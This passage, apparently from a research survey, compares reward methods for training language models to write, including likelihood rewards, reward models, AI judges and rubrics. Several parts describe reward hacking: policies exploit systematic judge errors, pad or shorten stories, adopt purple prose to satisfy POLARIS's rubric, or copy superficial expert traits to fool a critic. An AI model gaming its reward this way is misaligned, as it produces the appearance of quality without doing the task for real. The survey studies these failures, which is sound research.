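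Rewarding a match to the reference also penalises a chain of thought that settles on one option. Suppose half of writers would give a prompt a comic ending and half a tragic one. A plan for a comic ending might give the comic reference a probability of 0.9 and the tragic one 0.1, for an average log-probability of (ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) ÷ 2 = −1.20. A vague plan that leaves both at 0.5 scores −0.69, so training favours it, although a writer has to choose an ending. JEPO's group bound largely removes this penalty, because a group with one comic plan and one tragic plan also gives each ending an average probability of 0.5.

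### DARL and answers that differ from the reference

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, tried to reward answers that depart from the reference without needing a judge. They started from RLPR's reward, the average probability of the reference answer's tokens after a chain of thought. DARL calculates the same average for the answer that the policy gave after that thought, and then subtracts:

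d = average for the reference − average for the policy's answer

If the result is negative, d is 0. The policy gets a small bonus for d, provided that d is no more than a tenth of the reference's average:

R = 0.99 × average for the reference + 0.01 × d

When d is above the limit, only the first term counts. Suppose the average for the reference is 0.60, so that the limit is 0.06:

| Average for the policy's answer | d | Within the limit? | Reward |
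|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | yes | 0.5940 |
| 0.56 | 0.04 | yes | 0.5944 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | no | 0.5940 |

Huang and colleagues reason that if both answers are about equally probable after the same thought, they probably agree in substance. The policy can then safely explore other wordings. The limit grows with the probability of the reference, so the policy has more freedom on questions it can already answer.

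The formula measures this only indirectly, by comparing two probabilities. It doesn't measure whether the two answers use different words or whether the policy's answer is good, so a wrong answer gets the bonus if it is slightly less probable than the reference. The bonus is at most about a thousandth of the main reward, so it can affect the ranking only when several thoughts are almost equally good.

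Even so, Qwen2.5-7B's score on WritingBench, where another model grades the responses, was higher after training with DARL (70.9) than with RLPR (67.5). Making the bonus ten times as large lowered the score to 68.3. Adding the bonus to VeriFree raised its score only from 69.5 to 70.0. The developers' instruction-tuned version of the model scored 80.7, so none of these rewards was a good substitute for ordinary training in writing.

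To measure variety, Huang and colleagues had another model reword the reference answers. People checked 2,000 of the reworded answers and confirmed that these still agreed with the originals. Training with DARL made the reworded answers more probable than training with RLPR did. DARL therefore seems to make a policy more tolerant of paraphrase, but the experiments don't show that it would help with an answer like the garden burial, which isn't a paraphrase of the picture book.

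### What a judge can reward

A judge or a learned reward model can assess a response without a reference. It can detect that a running plan ignores a bad knee, accept either way of telling a child about the cat, and give a refusal a high score.

Bhaskar and colleagues used a reward model of this kind to train policies to think before they respond, a method they called reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). They first fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning Gemini wrote for them. They then trained the policy on 7,500 requests from real users. For each request, the policy wrote a chain of thought and a response, and the reward model, which was trained on human preferences, scored the response. For comparison, they trained other models in the same way but without a chain of thought.

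The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100. PopQA tests knowledge of obscure facts.

| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative Writing V3 | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.0 | 32.1 | 55.0 | 36.4 |
| Fine-tuning on Gemini's reasoning and responses | 14.3 | 34.5 | 78.7 | 32.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without thinking | 42.0 | 45.6 | 83.6 | 31.8 |
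| Reinforcement learning with thinking (RLMT) | 50.4 | 58.7 | 84.3 | 34.0 |

Thinking helped considerably on general requests, whereas in Meta's experiments on long answers the chains of thought almost disappeared. A plan can improve a response that the policy writes itself, even if the same plan would do little to help it predict what somebody else wrote.

The benefit for creative writing is much less clear. Most of the improvement came from imitating Gemini, and thinking added only 0.7 points. When Bhaskar and colleagues started from the base version of the same model, the policy that thought first scored 80.9 on creative writing, compared with 84.2 for the one that didn't.

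The reward model did not guarantee truth either. The final model recalled slightly fewer obscure facts than the original, although most of the loss happened during fine-tuning and RLMT recovered part of it. A reward model trained on people's preferences can fail to penalize a false statement when the people who compared the responses didn't notice it.

### How well judges agree with readers

*LitBench* tests judges on 2,480 pairs of stories in which one story got clearly more upvotes than the other. Longer stories tend to get more upvotes, so Fein and colleagues balanced the pairs for length so that a judge couldn't succeed just by choosing the longer story. They also used only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, since older stories have had more time to collect votes.

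The best off-the-shelf judge tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, which picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and small open models scored 56% to 60%. Reward models trained on other Reddit stories reached 78%, but accuracy fell to 72% when a trained model explained its reasoning before choosing.

Upvotes measure popularity with one community on one day, and a joke may get more of them than a better story. The trained reward model was also much less accurate on new material. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. The 46 people who compared these pairs chose the one the reward model had picked as best only 56.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning depends on this kind of comparison between newly generated texts.

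Screenwriters also often disagree with off-the-shelf AI judges. *Rewarding Creativity* tested judges on 500 pairs of stories that screenwriters had compared. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the screenwriters on 62.0% of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 60.0%. The paper's own judge, trained partly on screenwriters' choices, agreed on 68.3%.

An imperfect judge can still be useful in training, because its random errors tend to average out over many attempts. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to exploit them. When the researchers trained a story-writing model with their judge, people preferred its stories to those from the same model before reinforcement learning in 72.4% of comparisons, and preferred the earlier model's in 17.5%. People also preferred its stories in 62.7% of comparisons with those from a model trained with a much less accurate judge, so the better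 judge led to better stories.

### Rubrics and flattery

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing policy against a fixed rubric. Its reward climbed steadily to near the maximum, but its stories did not keep improving in comparisons with the untrained model's. In another experiment, they trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

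In their remedy, a frozen copy of the original model compares the policy's eight attempts in pairs, and each attempt's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The training code also adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the older ones share the rest, so the target changes before the policy can exploit it for long.

On one set of story prompts, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's 73.9% of the time. Training with a fixed rubric gave 57.5% with ordinary scores and 69.6% with pairwise comparisons. Most of the benefit for stories therefore came from comparing attempts, and changing the criteria added less. Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs each and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than most results on creative writing, which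 rely on AI judges alone.

The same method improved answers to health questions, where truth and safety matter more than originality. The criteria can be concrete, such as whether a response lists the side effects of any treatment it suggests. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. But Motwani and colleagues drew their training criteria from the benchmark's own rubrics, so the test was close to what the policy was trained on. Under a rubric like this, a response would at least earn no points for recommending butter for a burn just because a forum reply had done so.

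*POLARIS* uses a rubric that rewards qualities such as a distinctive voice and rich themes. Models trained on those qualities began to earn reward with purple prose, so *POLARIS* added a penalty for overwrought language. It also had to address very short stories, which got inflated scores because they had fewer sentences in which the judge could find faults.

These corrections worked only partly. Training with the rubric and occasional human examples raised the model's average on that rubric from 18.5 to 52.1, as scored by a different AI model. Two people then rated 60 stories and other long texts from the models being compared. By their ratings, the trained model won 67.5% of its comparisons with the original, counting a tie as half a win. But they still found some of its language heavy and full of jargon, and some of its details contradictory. Developers can add a penalty for each fault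 they notice, but training may then produce another that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Prediction rewards and judges on the same task

Few researchers have compared a likelihood reward with a judge on the same writing task. *Escaping the Verifier* does so for poetry, using as its judge a critic that is the same language model as the policy. The critic is given an expert's poem and the policy's poem. Training rewards the critic for picking the expert's poem and the policy for misleading the critic. Because the critic learns along with the policy, the policy can't exploit one fixed set of preferences.

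The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 graded the poems from 0 to 100 and compared them with the experts' poems. The mathematics column shows how often the models solved problems from a separate collection after training on it.

| Training | Poetry score | Wins against expert poems | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 1.2% | 44.2% |
| Likelihood reward | 55.4 | 3.9% | 49.3% |
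| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.4 | 5.9% | 42.3% |
| Critic | 77.3 | 25.0% | 57.5% |

All three methods learned from the same expert texts, so the difference lies in how they used them. The likelihood reward beat supervised fine-tuning in mathematics but fell well behind it in poetry. To earn a reward from the critic, the policy only had to write a poem that could pass for an expert's, so a good poem on a different idea could still succeed. But the critic learns what distinguishes expert poems, which may have little to do with quality. For example, if all the experts used old-fashioned spelling, the policy could earn a reward by copying it.

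The result may depend on what the likelihood reward scores. In *Escaping the Verifier*, it scored only the policy's reasoning, so nothing in the training assessed the poems the policy wrote. The reward in *OPERA* also depends on the response, and policies trained with it improved on writing tests. However, those policies had first learned from 20,000 examples of reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement. AI models graded the writing in both cases, and a judge trained to resemble human readers might have ranked the methods differently.
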